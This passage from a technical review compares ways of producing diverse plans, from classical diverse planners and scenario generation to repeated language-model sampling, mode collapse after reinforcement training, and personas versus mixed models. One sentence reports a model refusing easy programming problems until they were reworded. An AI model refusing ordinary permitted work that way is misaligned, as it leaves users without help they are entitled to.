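| SymK | 746 | 243 | 758 | 375 |
| FI, keeping the first plans it finds | 587 | 74 | 631 | 102 |
| FI, then extracting plans by summed action distance | 404 | 43 | 443 | 65 |
| FBI | 213 | 114 | 65 | 58 |

The best of these planners returned five plans on only about half of the tasks. FBI, which Abdelwahed and colleagues describe as an experimental planner, solved far fewer. They attribute this mainly to its simple encoding, which allows one action per step.

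Where FBI did succeed, its plans were more varied than FI's. On 183 tasks that both planners solved, FBI's five shortest plans covered 4.4 behaviours on average, while FI's first five covered 3.4. Choosing five of FI's plans to cover more behaviours raised its average only to 3.6. The comparison favoured FBI because it used the same features that FBI was built to vary.

More surprisingly, the extra computation needed to choose plans by action distance did not make them more diverse, at least as measured by features such as which resources a plan uses and the order in which it achieves its goals. On the 393 tasks that both FI and SymK solved, SymK's five shortest plans covered an average of 2.5 behaviours, FI's first five covered 3.3, and five of FI's plans chosen by summed action distance covered 3.2.

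Padding can still be a problem when the user names the features. Plan length was one of the features in these experiments, so when longer plans are allowed, adding useless actions can move a plan into a new cell. To prevent this, the user has to choose features that padding can't change, such as the number of trucks that deliver something.

### Choosing a set for a user whose preferences are unclear

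If the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences, Nguyen and colleagues recommend returning a small set of plans that are all at least a minimum distance apart. They assume that a user is less likely to find plans equally good if they have different actions, states or causal links. A varied set is then more likely to include one of the user's favourites.

They illustrate this with five plans, of which the user likes two best, two somewhat less and one least. Two plans picked at random from the same preference level include a favourite half the time, and two from different levels include one 75% of the time. Picking any two of the five at random includes a favourite 70% of the time, so requiring different levels adds only five percentage points in this example. The planner also doesn't have the user's preference levels, so it has to rely on the distance between plans, which may not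 reflect them.

More often the planner knows something. A traveller may care about time and cost without being able to say exactly how much one matters compared with the other. Nguyen and colleagues score a plan as

*w* × time + (1 − *w*) × cost,

where a lower score is better and the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. The planner doesn't know *w*, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values. For each value, it assumes that the user would take the plan with the lowest score in the set. Averaging those lowest scores over the distribution gives the set's Integrated Convex Preference, or ICP. The planner looks for a set of at most *k* plans with the lowest ICP.

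Their example has seven plans.

| Plan | Time | Cost | Weight on time for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | none |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | none |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | none |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | below 0.67 |

If all weights are equally likely, offering only plan 7 gives an ICP of 8.5. Adding plan 1 lowers it to 7.36, and then adding plan 3 lowers it only to 7.32, so most of the benefit comes from having one cheap plan and one fast one.

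A hybrid method builds the set by drawing a few weights at random, finding the best plan for each, and then looking for plans that lower the ICP of the whole set. Random drawing alone would return plan 7 in about two-thirds of the draws in this example. It also takes no account of the plans already in the set. Suppose the set holds plans 2 and 5, and the next weight drawn is 0.8. Plan 1 beats plan 7 at that weight, but adding plan 1 gives the set an ICP of about 10.05, while adding plan 7 gives 7.71.

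Nguyen and colleagues tested these methods on 60 tasks, allowing up to ten plans and ten minutes per task. The random-weight method beat a planner set to produce diverse plans on 56 tasks, and the hybrid beat it on 57. The hybrid usually beat the random-weight method, but often lost on large tasks, where finding the first few plans took most of the time. The comparison used ICP, which these methods are designed to lower, and involved no users. The results still suggest that even a rough idea of the user's priorities helps more than seeking diversity alone.

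A weighted sum can miss reasonable choices. Plans 2 and 5 are non-dominated, but no weight makes either of them best. The same is true of buying out the lowest streets in the flood example, because either the wetland or the sea wall scores better for every weighting of cost against damage. But a council that can spend at most 70 million and wants to avoid as much damage as possible should choose the buyout. A planner that searches only for a low ICP might never return the buyout.

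### Scenarios with different outcomes

Scenario planning, which Shell popularised in the early 1970s, prepares an organisation for several plausible futures instead of one forecast. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) treats it as a diverse planning problem in which two scenarios count as different only if they end differently.

An analyst writes a formal model of the actors, what they want and which events can happen. The analyst also picks the "drivers", the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another, and limits the number of events. There is no goal, so a story may end in any state. The program rejects stories that contradict themselves, leave the organisation's concerns unchanged, end as the organisation already expected or include actors who act for no reason. It then returns one story for each combination of driver values it can reach.

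In a simplified version of Shell's exercise, the two drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region is at war. With a limit of three events per scenario, the program returns two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing country's economy grows. A war with a divided cartel takes four events, so it doesn't appear. With a higher limit it would appear once, even if those events could happen in several different orders.

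A larger case study models which of six countries might go to war with each other, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. It has 65 types of action, and the drivers are whether each of the 15 pairs of countries is at war. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes, across which five different pairs fought. By the start of 2026, three of those pairs had exchanged attacks (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

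The researchers present the comparison as an illustration. It doesn't test forecasting, because they built the model after the wars had happened. They also count a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. The stories can be odd. In the one that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support.

The limit on events also excludes some futures. In a second case study, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included container lines diverting their ships, as they did from December 2023. They didn't include European factories stopping for lack of parts, which happened in January 2024, because the model needs more than five events to reach that outcome. In the conflict study, raising the limit from five events to seven increased the number of outcomes from eight to eleven, but took more time and memory.

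### What the planners guarantee

These planners guarantee that every action in a returned plan is possible in the planner's model when it occurs, that the plan reaches the goal if there is one, and that its cost is within any bound the planner enforces. Plans written by a language model come without these guarantees. Abdelwahed and colleagues note, for example, that scenarios written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent.

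Some planners can also prove that they have found every plan within the bound, by completing an exhaustive search. For example, if Polyscene returns eight outcomes, no story that satisfies its rules can reach a ninth in five events. There is no such guarantee if the planner runs out of time or if it searches by repairing one draft after another. The most similar approach in the next section, asking a language model for another plan until it starts repeating itself, doesn't provide the guarantee either.

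All of this holds only inside the model. During a drought, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, but Polyscene couldn't propose that because its shipping model had no railway. The researchers could draw on an existing catalogue of political events for the conflict model, but no such catalogue existed for shipping, so they assembled 17 types of action from five sources and decided themselves what each one required and changed.

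If the model wrongly shows a bridge staying open during the flood, the planner may return ten plans that differ widely by every measure but all cross that bridge. The four flood proposals had a similar problem because they all relied on the outdated tide record. Diverse planning therefore supports the tradeoff claim more than the error claim, although it can give the town a backup if a truck breaks down.

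A planning algorithm suits the sandbag delivery well because the town can list the trucks, the roads and what each action does. It is much less suited to choosing between a sea wall and a wetland, because someone would first have to specify how a restored marsh will affect a storm surge twenty years from now, and engineers may disagree about that.

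## Getting different plans from one language model

A language model can draft plans for both a sea wall and a wetland without anyone first specifying what every action does. The easiest way to get several plans is repeated sampling, or running the same model on the same prompt many times. Repeated sampling often produces a plan that works where a single try would have failed, but it is much less reliable at producing plans that differ from one another.

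### How coverage grows with more tries

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem in mathematics and programming. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one try and 7.1% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, another model solved 15.9% in one try and 56% in 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one try. A problem counted as solved if any try passed, so on the mathematics problems a lucky guess at the final number counted.

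Those models are obsolete, but current ones still gain from retries. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 250 pieces of software with security flaws to find and repair. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) set long programming tasks in which each step builds on the last. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) ran a small model on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults. The last column below gives the coverage the same single-try rate would produce if failures were unrelated.

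| Task | Model | One try | Several tries | If failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security repair | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% (4 tries) | 98.8% |
| Security repair | GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% (4 tries) | 98.4% |
| Security repair | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% (4 tries) | 96.8% |
| Long programming tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% (4 tries) | 55.9% |
| Long programming tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% (4 tries) | 34.7% |
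| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% (8 tries) | over 99.9% |

Actual coverage is well below the last column because tasks vary in difficulty, and retries help only on tasks where the outcome varies. GPT-6 Astra repaired 138 of the 250 programs on all four tries and had mixed results on only 44. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66, so it gained more from retrying. The much weaker DeepSeek model had mixed results on 92 and after four tries had overtaken GPT-6 Astra.

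Some tasks remain unsolved even with repeated attempts. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of command-line tasks in one try and 27.9% in three, but it solved none in 20 of the 46 task families. There is less evidence outside mathematics and code. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on finding the right place to click on a screen, and taking eight samples raised coverage by 5 to 11 percentage points over each model's most likely answer. Someone still has to pick the good answer from the set, which Bay and Yearick consider the real bottleneck.

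### Why the growth often follows a power law

On a single task, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. Across a whole set of tasks, Brown and colleagues found much slower growth. For *k* tries, it often came close to

−log(coverage) ≈ *a* × *k*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. When coverage is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so each doubling of the number of tries divides that share by 2ᵇ.

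Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that very hard tasks can account for the difference. Suppose the tasks' success rates, *s*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that *k* tries all fail is then the integral of (1 − *s*)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Nine tries leave 10% of tasks unsolved, and 99 tries leave 1%. Most tasks still unsolved after *k* tries have a success rate below about 1/*k*, and about 1/*k* of all tasks are that hard. More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *s*ᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with *k*, while the average over all problems followed a power law.

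Extending such a curve beyond the number of tries researchers ran is risky. A task with a success rate of 1 in 500 fails sixteen tries in a row 97% of the time, so it usually looks impossible, yet a thousand tries would solve it about 86% of the time. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that testing more tasks doesn't generally remove this uncertainty. In four cases from Brown and colleagues' data, sixteen tries per task left the failure rate at a thousand tries uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600.

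### Many correct answers, few different ones

A model can have high coverage even if its successful plans are all alike. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of problems with many correct answers each. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses, so rewording a solution doesn't count as finding a new one. If *q*ᵢ is the share of a model's correct answers that use solution *i*, then two correct answers chosen at random use different solutions with probability 1 − Σ*q*ᵢ².

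The seven current models tested were nearly always correct, but their answers were no more varied than an even choice among 1.2 to 1.5 solutions, with Claude Opus 5 at the low end and DeepSeek V4 Pro at the high end. When asked to colour the points of a network according to certain rules, GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its answers right, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, about 19% of the pairs would have been identical. Asking 512 times didn't uncover the remaining colourings. On a set of Python problems with several hundred solutions each, 512 tries found between one and four solutions per problem.

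The result was better on the task most like planning, which was choosing ingredients under a set of constraints. Two correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol differed between 39% and 53% of the time, depending on the difficulty. Flood plans can vary far more than lists of ingredients, but nobody has a program that can tell when two flood plans are really the same.

### Ways to make samples differ

Raising the temperature is the simplest change. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off and raised the temperature from 0 to 2. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight tries rose from 65.6% to 79.4%, and the average number of different correct solutions rose from 0.67 to 1.15. The accuracy of individual answers fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. This trade-off is worthwhile if a program can check every answer. For Kimi K3, however, raising the temperature from 1.0 to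 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, and most of its answers ran to the length limit.

Random sampling also wastes samples on exact duplicates. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) replaces random sampling with a systematic search through the likely continuations. The search never returns the same text twice, but two different texts can still describe the same plan.

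Rewording the prompt can make a model's answers much more or less accurate, and can also change how varied they are. When d'Aliberti and colleagues worded the easiest Python problems more directly, Claude Opus 5 stopped refusing to answer and its accuracy rose from 60% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 90% to 21%, partly because of formatting errors. Claude's answers became more varied, while GPT's became less varied. Using several wordings at least keeps the council from relying on a single bad one. The next section examines personas, which are a special case of rewording.

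Another approach varies the ideas before the model writes any solution. In PlanSearch, which Evan Wang, Federico Cassano and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model first lists short observations about a programming problem. Software groups these into different subsets, and the model makes further observations based on each subset. The model turns each line of thought into a plan in words and then into a program. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one of 200 programs written this way was correct for 77.0% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with 60.6% for 200 ordinary samples. Each program takes several extra calls to the model, and an odd combination of observations can lead to a worse program than the model's first idea. The published test covered only code, but for the flood plans, one subset might pair "the marsh used to absorb storm surges" with "the lowest streets flood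 first".

Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks a model for several answers in one response, each with a probability. A typical prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while asking for a distribution brings out more of the range it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting, and the researchers reported no loss of factual accuracy or safety. A council would be wrong to read these probabilities as the chances that each plan will work.

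The user can also show the model its earlier plans and ask for one unlike them. This resembles the minimum distance in Nguyen and colleagues' planner, except that no program enforces the difference between plans. In *NoveltyBench*, a 2025 test of open-ended questions, such requests produced more varied answers. But the model must write the plans one after another, and each prompt is longer than the last. Later plans may also be different mainly because they are worse, once the sensible options run out.

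In evolutionary search, software keeps a pool of plans, scores them, has the model revise or combine the better ones, and repeats. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Kuang-Huei Lee, Ian Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on travel and scheduling problems. The method solved more than 98% of them using Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also did better than generating plans independently and keeping the best, given the same amount of computation. This is some of the most direct evidence about plans, but the method depends on a program that can score an itinerary and identify its faults. Selection also tends to fill the pool with descendants of one early success, so the method keeps several pools mostly separate.

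All these methods help most on hard tasks. With *n* independent tries that each succeed with probability *s*, a small increase in *s* raises coverage, the chance that at least one try succeeds, by *n*(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. For ten tries, that factor is 10 when *s* is close to zero and only 0.00000001 when *s* is 0.9. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this with models that refine a whole text over several passes, using a penalty that pushes simultaneous samples apart. On 61 school mathematics problems that ordinary sampling never solved, coverage rose by 54 percentage points. Coverage did not rise on problems the model already solved more than 35% of the time. On a harder set of problems, coverage of the never-solved group rose by only 17 points. The penalty also broke up some unanimous correct answers, which can make a majority vote go wrong.

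### Why post-training narrows the output

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it is new or repeats a familiar one.

Even so, the process can favour whichever correct answer is most probable at the start. In a simplified model, each answer has an internal score *z*, and its probability is proportional to *e*ᶻ. If correct answers have a total probability *P*, training raises the score of a correct answer with probability π at a rate proportional to π(1 − *P*). Suppose a language model proposes a sound sea wall 30% of the time, a sound wetland 10% of the time and a bad plan otherwise. The wall's score then rises three times as fast as the wetland's (0.18 against 0.06), so the gap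 between them widens until, in the idealised version, the wall has all the probability.

There are other explanations, and more than one may be true. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points to these methods' mathematical objective, which heavily penalises bad answers but barely penalises the loss of good alternatives. For training on human ratings, Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame raters' preference for familiar-sounding text, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) repeats this explanation.

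d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a small model before and after training, using three versions of the method on five kinds of problem. Its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily reduce coverage, since a model can solve more problems while solving each in fewer ways.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured coverage directly by drawing 256 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training it on mathematics. The figures for the trained model are averages of three training runs.

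| Tries | Olympiad-level problems, before | After | Easier problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 34.5% | 74.1% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 82.0% | 95.1% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

On the harder problems, training more than doubled single-try accuracy but slightly lowered coverage at 256 tries. The 0.8-point drop is about as large as the variation between training runs, although all three runs finished below the original model. On the easier problems, training raised coverage at every number of tries. On these figures, the trained model looks better for a council that wants five plans, because the original catches up only on the harder problems, and only after more than 64 tries.

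Zhou argues that the losses come from problems the original model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of training groups of eight answers contain no correct answer to reinforce, while training on other problems changes the same weights. He reports that coverage at 256 tries fell by 39 points on these problems. However, his counts are hard to reconcile, because one table gives 201 lost problems overall and another gives 654 in this category alone.

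Zhou reports that Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in 2025 with several training methods and families of models. *ProRL*, a study by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues from the same year, reported the opposite. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model failed however many times they sampled it. Developers may also be able to prevent the loss. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where it rarely succeeded, it reached 29.0% in one try and 73.0% in 256 tries. d'Aliberti and colleagues had their model rehearse one example of every correct solution it had found, and both accuracy and variety rose. This evidence all comes from mathematics, code and small puzzles. A council that rents a finished model also can't retrain it.

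### Variety in what agents do

Two studies that measured variety in the steps an agent takes give rather different impressions. Both used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. In *Rep2Skill* (2026), 83% of pairs of a small model's runs on the same task were taking different actions by the fifth step. Those runs include failures, and an agent that wanders without making progress will also take many different actions.

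In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found little variety among successful runs after ordinary training. When they added a reward for visiting different places, their measure of variety in location rose by about half and the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Success fell further when they rewarded different types of action, to 86.8% in one version. On tasks with known alternative solutions, training for variety raised success by 7.5 points when something in the environment changed, and by 8.3 points when the user restricted which locations the agent could use. These tests are closer to the council's reason for wanting alternatives, which is to have a second plan when the first becomes impossible.

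### Several plans or one longer attempt

Writing *n* plans costs roughly *n* times as much as writing one, but it need not take longer, because the software can run them in parallel. If a program can check the results, many cheap tries may beat one expensive one. In the security tests, four tries with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $0.16 and repaired 73.6% of the programs at least once, while one try with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 and repaired 67.1%. Brown and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2024, but it depended on the task. For the same amount of computing, a small model gave better coverage than a large one on school mathematics, but the large model almost always did better on competitive programming.

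Instead of making several separate attempts, a model can use the same amount of computation to reason for longer or revise a single draft. Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems in 2024. On easy problems, the model did best when it used all its computation to revise one answer, because the first draft was usually close. On harder problems, it did best with a mixture of separate attempts and revision, because revision can't easily fix a draft that starts from the wrong idea.

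Cutting reasoning to make room for more tries can backfire. When d'Aliberti and colleagues turned reasoning off, all five models they tested solved fewer problems in eight tries, and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 98.1% to 75.2%. They didn't give both settings the same total budget, so this doesn't settle how to divide a fixed one. Longer runs don't guarantee success either. In the command-line tests, failed runs tended to be longer, probably because harder tasks take more steps.

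For the council, a reasonable split would give each plan enough reasoning to get the costs and tides right, and use the rest to generate plans that start from different ideas.

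## Personas compared with separately trained models

Plans that start from different ideas can come from one model prompted with several personas or from several separately trained models. Personas are cheap and work with a rented model, but they all use the same weights. A separately trained model may have different knowledge and make different mistakes, but it may also produce worse plans.

### How deep the differences go

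To write a plan, a proposer in effect reads the task, recalls facts, thinks of options, works out their consequences and writes up one option. The table lists ways of making proposers differ, roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| What differs | What it can change | What the proposers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that starts the random draws) | Which likely option the model happens to write up, and chance slips along the way | How likely each option was |
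| Prompt wording | How the model reads the task | Everything learned in training |
| Persona | Which concerns come first, and the style of the write-up | Knowledge and ways of estimating |
| Information and tools | The facts the model starts from, and which calculations it can check | How it interprets those facts |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Habits, preferences and some specialist knowledge | Most of what the original model learned |
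| Base model | Knowledge, options and reasoning | The developer's data sources and methods |
| Developer | All of these, including the choice of training data | Much of the same public text |

Separately trained models differ more deeply than copies of one model, but giving the copies different information can be more useful. Models from four developers could all rely on the outdated tide record, whereas giving the current record to one of four copies of the same model would at least produce a discrepancy for the council to notice.

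*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested a shallow form of diversity, varying the sampling temperature, by taking majority votes over repeated answers from 23 open-weight models. Sampling at a range of temperatures instead of one changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

A model's specialty or developer can be a poor guide to how it differs from other models. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with physics and chemistry specialists that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base. The general model did better in every science, and its lead was largest in physics and chemistry. The specialists solved some questions that it missed, but those were spread about evenly across subjects. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 made very similar errors even though they come from different companies,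 while Qwen3.5 and its predecessor Qwen3 made different ones.

### Two mixed agents against sixteen identical ones

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of personas and of different models separately. They used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven benchmarks covering school mathematics, science exams, formal logic, medicine, common misconceptions, everyday situations and ambiguous pronouns. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted on the answer or debated it for four rounds. The results below are for voting.

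| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best average accuracy at any team size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas, same model | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Personas alone raised the best accuracy by half a point, different models alone by six points, and the two together by eleven. Debate gave similar results, except that teams with only personas needed 12 agents to match 16 identical agents.

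The claim that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones comes from the last row, where two diverse agents averaged 67.7% and sixteen identical ones averaged 65.3%. The 65.3% is an average over the three models, so it includes teams built from the weakest. But on formal logic, the claim also holds against the best single model. Two mixed agents with personas scored 48.4%, while sixteen copies of Qwen scored 44.4%, a difference of five questions out of 126.

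Much of that advantage disappears if the single-model team is also given personas. In formal logic votes, the mixed team then scored between 1.6 points below and 4.0 points above the best single-model team, depending on team size. Yang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 14 points from mixing models, but in debate rather than voting. Two of their tables give different averages for the two-agent mixed team, 67.7% and 72.5%.

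### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain their results in terms of "effective channels", meaning independent sources of evidence about the answer. Two agents that reason the same way count as one channel. In their model, each channel has a probability α of revealing each missing piece of evidence, so *K* channels leave on average at most a share (1 − α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty. With α = 0.3, five channels leave at most about 17% on average. In this model, any channel might find any piece of evidence, so it can't represent tasks that every proposer fails. Those tasks limited coverage in the half-impossible case.

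Counting channels exactly would require knowing the right answers, so the researchers estimate the number from the agents' text:

1. An embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, turns each agent's full answer into a vector of length 1.
2. A program puts the cosine similarity of every pair of answers into an *n* × *n* matrix and divides it by *n*, the number of agents.
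3. It finds the matrix's eigenvalues λⱼ. They add up to 1 and show how evenly the answers spread over separate directions.
4. The estimate is *K*\* = 2ᴴ, where *H* = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ.

*K*\* is 1 if all the answers have the same vector and *n* if no two have anything in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so their *K*\* is about 1.22. The figures for voting on the science exams were also low.

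| Team | *K*\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Both | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised *K*\* about three times as much as different models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. Choosing between them by *K*\* would therefore have meant choosing the smaller accuracy gain. Across all the experiments, the correlation between *K*\* and accuracy was 0.39, rising to 0.54 when the researchers counted channels only among correct answers. That version needs an answer key and is partly circular, because a team with more correct answers has more answers in which to count channels.

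### Whether the result holds for large models

Yang and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models, though they tested two small commercial models on formal logic. One of these, GPT-5 mini, scored 0% with two identical agents and 36% with personas. Guessing would score about 25%, so the identical agents probably had a problem with answer format that the personas fixed.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a hard multiple-choice exam, the best model was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the fifteen was right 97% of the time. Part of that gap comes from having fifteen tries, some of which are lucky guesses. On an easier mix of questions, the figures were 92% and 97%, and software that tried to predict which model to ask closed almost none of the gap.

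Chen also found that when models were about equally good, a mixed team beat repeated samples from one model. Mixing models therefore still seems to help when they are large, at least if they are similarly capable. There is no evidence yet that two large models can replace sixteen copies of one.

### Choosing a set of personas

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested whether the choice of personas in a set matters. They compared two ways of selecting five personas from an existing pool. One selects personas so that nearly every persona in the pool is close to a selected one, and the other maximizes the smallest distance between any two selected personas. They also tested two ways of writing new personas. A sampling method fills the space of possible personas evenly, while an evolutionary method has a model rewrite personas and keeps the most isolated results.

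Choosing personas to represent the pool produces a very different set from choosing them to be spread out. The first method put 90% of the pool within a fixed distance of a chosen persona, and the second put only 0.5% within that distance. For a council, the first might select five typical residents and the second five people with very unusual lives.

Gemma 4 31B then listed uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. In the results below, diversity is how widely the ideas spread in embedding space, and originality is their distance from common uses. Language models rated creativity and utility.

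| Prompt | Diversity | Originality | Creativity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 10.8 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 11.9 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 13.6 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Evolved personas and a prompt written to encourage creativity | 6.11 | 17.7 | 3.39 | 3.38 |

Evolved personas raised diversity by 79% and lowered utility by 5%, and 98.5% of the ideas were still valid. The creativity prompt without personas raised diversity much more, to about 5.2, but its ideas were considerably less useful. More varied personas also tended to produce more varied answers, although the evidence is weak. The correlation was 0.40 for uses of objects, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78, and 0.55 for open-ended questions.

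Personas can also make a model less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who communicates in koans. For each of 23 models, they assembled teams of three personas, ranging from nearly identical to very different. Team members answered 100 questions per task, then revised their answers after reading each other's.

Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common-sense questions, compared with the same procedure without personas. Teams with the most varied personas recovered part of the loss. The researchers call this a "persona tax", because using personas at all seems to lower accuracy more than varying them raises it. Varying the personas more didn't make the members' first answers disagree more often.

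Using personas reduced performance less in more capable models. On two tasks, the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, did better with very different personas than with a vote over nine samples without personas. This result comes from only one model, and the study did not include a frontier model.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because Moon and colleagues measured the range of ideas, while Ferreira and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with known answers. The studies also used different personas. Yang and colleagues chose roles suited to the task, such as an expert mathematician, whereas a persona that answers in koans is poorly suited to arithmetic. A council might reasonably use personas to collect ideas for flood protection and then have the model calculate the costs without a persona.

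### When a persona changes only the wording

A hydrologist persona makes a model more likely to write "surge attenuation", and a treasurer persona makes it more likely to write "debt service". The model may still recommend the same sea wall at the same height under both personas, because that wall was already its most likely recommendation and neither persona added facts about tides. An embedding model may place the two plans far apart only because they use different words.

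To test for this, the council can run each persona several times and reduce every plan to a list of what to build, where, how large, at what cost and on which assumptions. It can then compare the lists using the "separation" measure from Moon and colleagues, which is the average distance between answers from different personas minus the average distance between answers from the same persona. They measured separation on embeddings and found 0.068 for random personas and 0.126 for evolved ones. Measuring it on the lists instead removes most of the effect of style.

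Suppose the plans differ only in whether they recommend a wall or a wetland. If the hydrologist recommends a wall with probability *p* and the treasurer with probability *q*, the hydrologist's plan differs from the treasurer's with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two plans from the hydrologist differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two from the treasurer with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the last two probabilities from the first gives a separation of (*p* − *q*)².

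With *p* = 70% and *q* = 60%, using different personas adds almost no variety beyond resampling the same one. Plans from different personas differ 46% of the time, and plans from the same persona differ 45% of the time, so the separation is only 0.01. With *p* = 20% and *q* = 80%, the separation is 0.36.

A high separation shows that personas change the recommendation, but they might still make the same mistakes. Checking for shared mistakes requires tasks with known answers. If two personas fail on the same tasks as often as two runs of the model without a persona, the personas haven't made the errors any more independent.

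### The case against mixing models

In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models each draft an answer and another model, the aggregator, combines the drafts into a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using different models for the drafts consistently gave better results than using one model for all of them. A good drafter wasn't necessarily a good aggregator. WizardLM, for example, wrote useful drafts but was poor at combining other models' work.

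*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) challenged this with a version called Self-MoA, which takes all the drafts from the single best model. According to Chen, Self-MoA often beat the mixture, because adding different models usually meant adding worse ones. *VeriMoA* (2025) reports that, in the same work, results depended more on the drafts' quality than on their diversity, though both mattered.

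Marjanović and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested 23 models on hard science questions. They selected teams in eight ways, including by size, accuracy and diversity, and combined the answers by voting, by having a model judge them or by choosing a model in advance. Adding models nearly always lowered the team's result, often below that of its best member. Teams from a single model family did best relative to their best member, but usually still scored below it. The models ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so many of the mixed teams contained members much weaker than the best.

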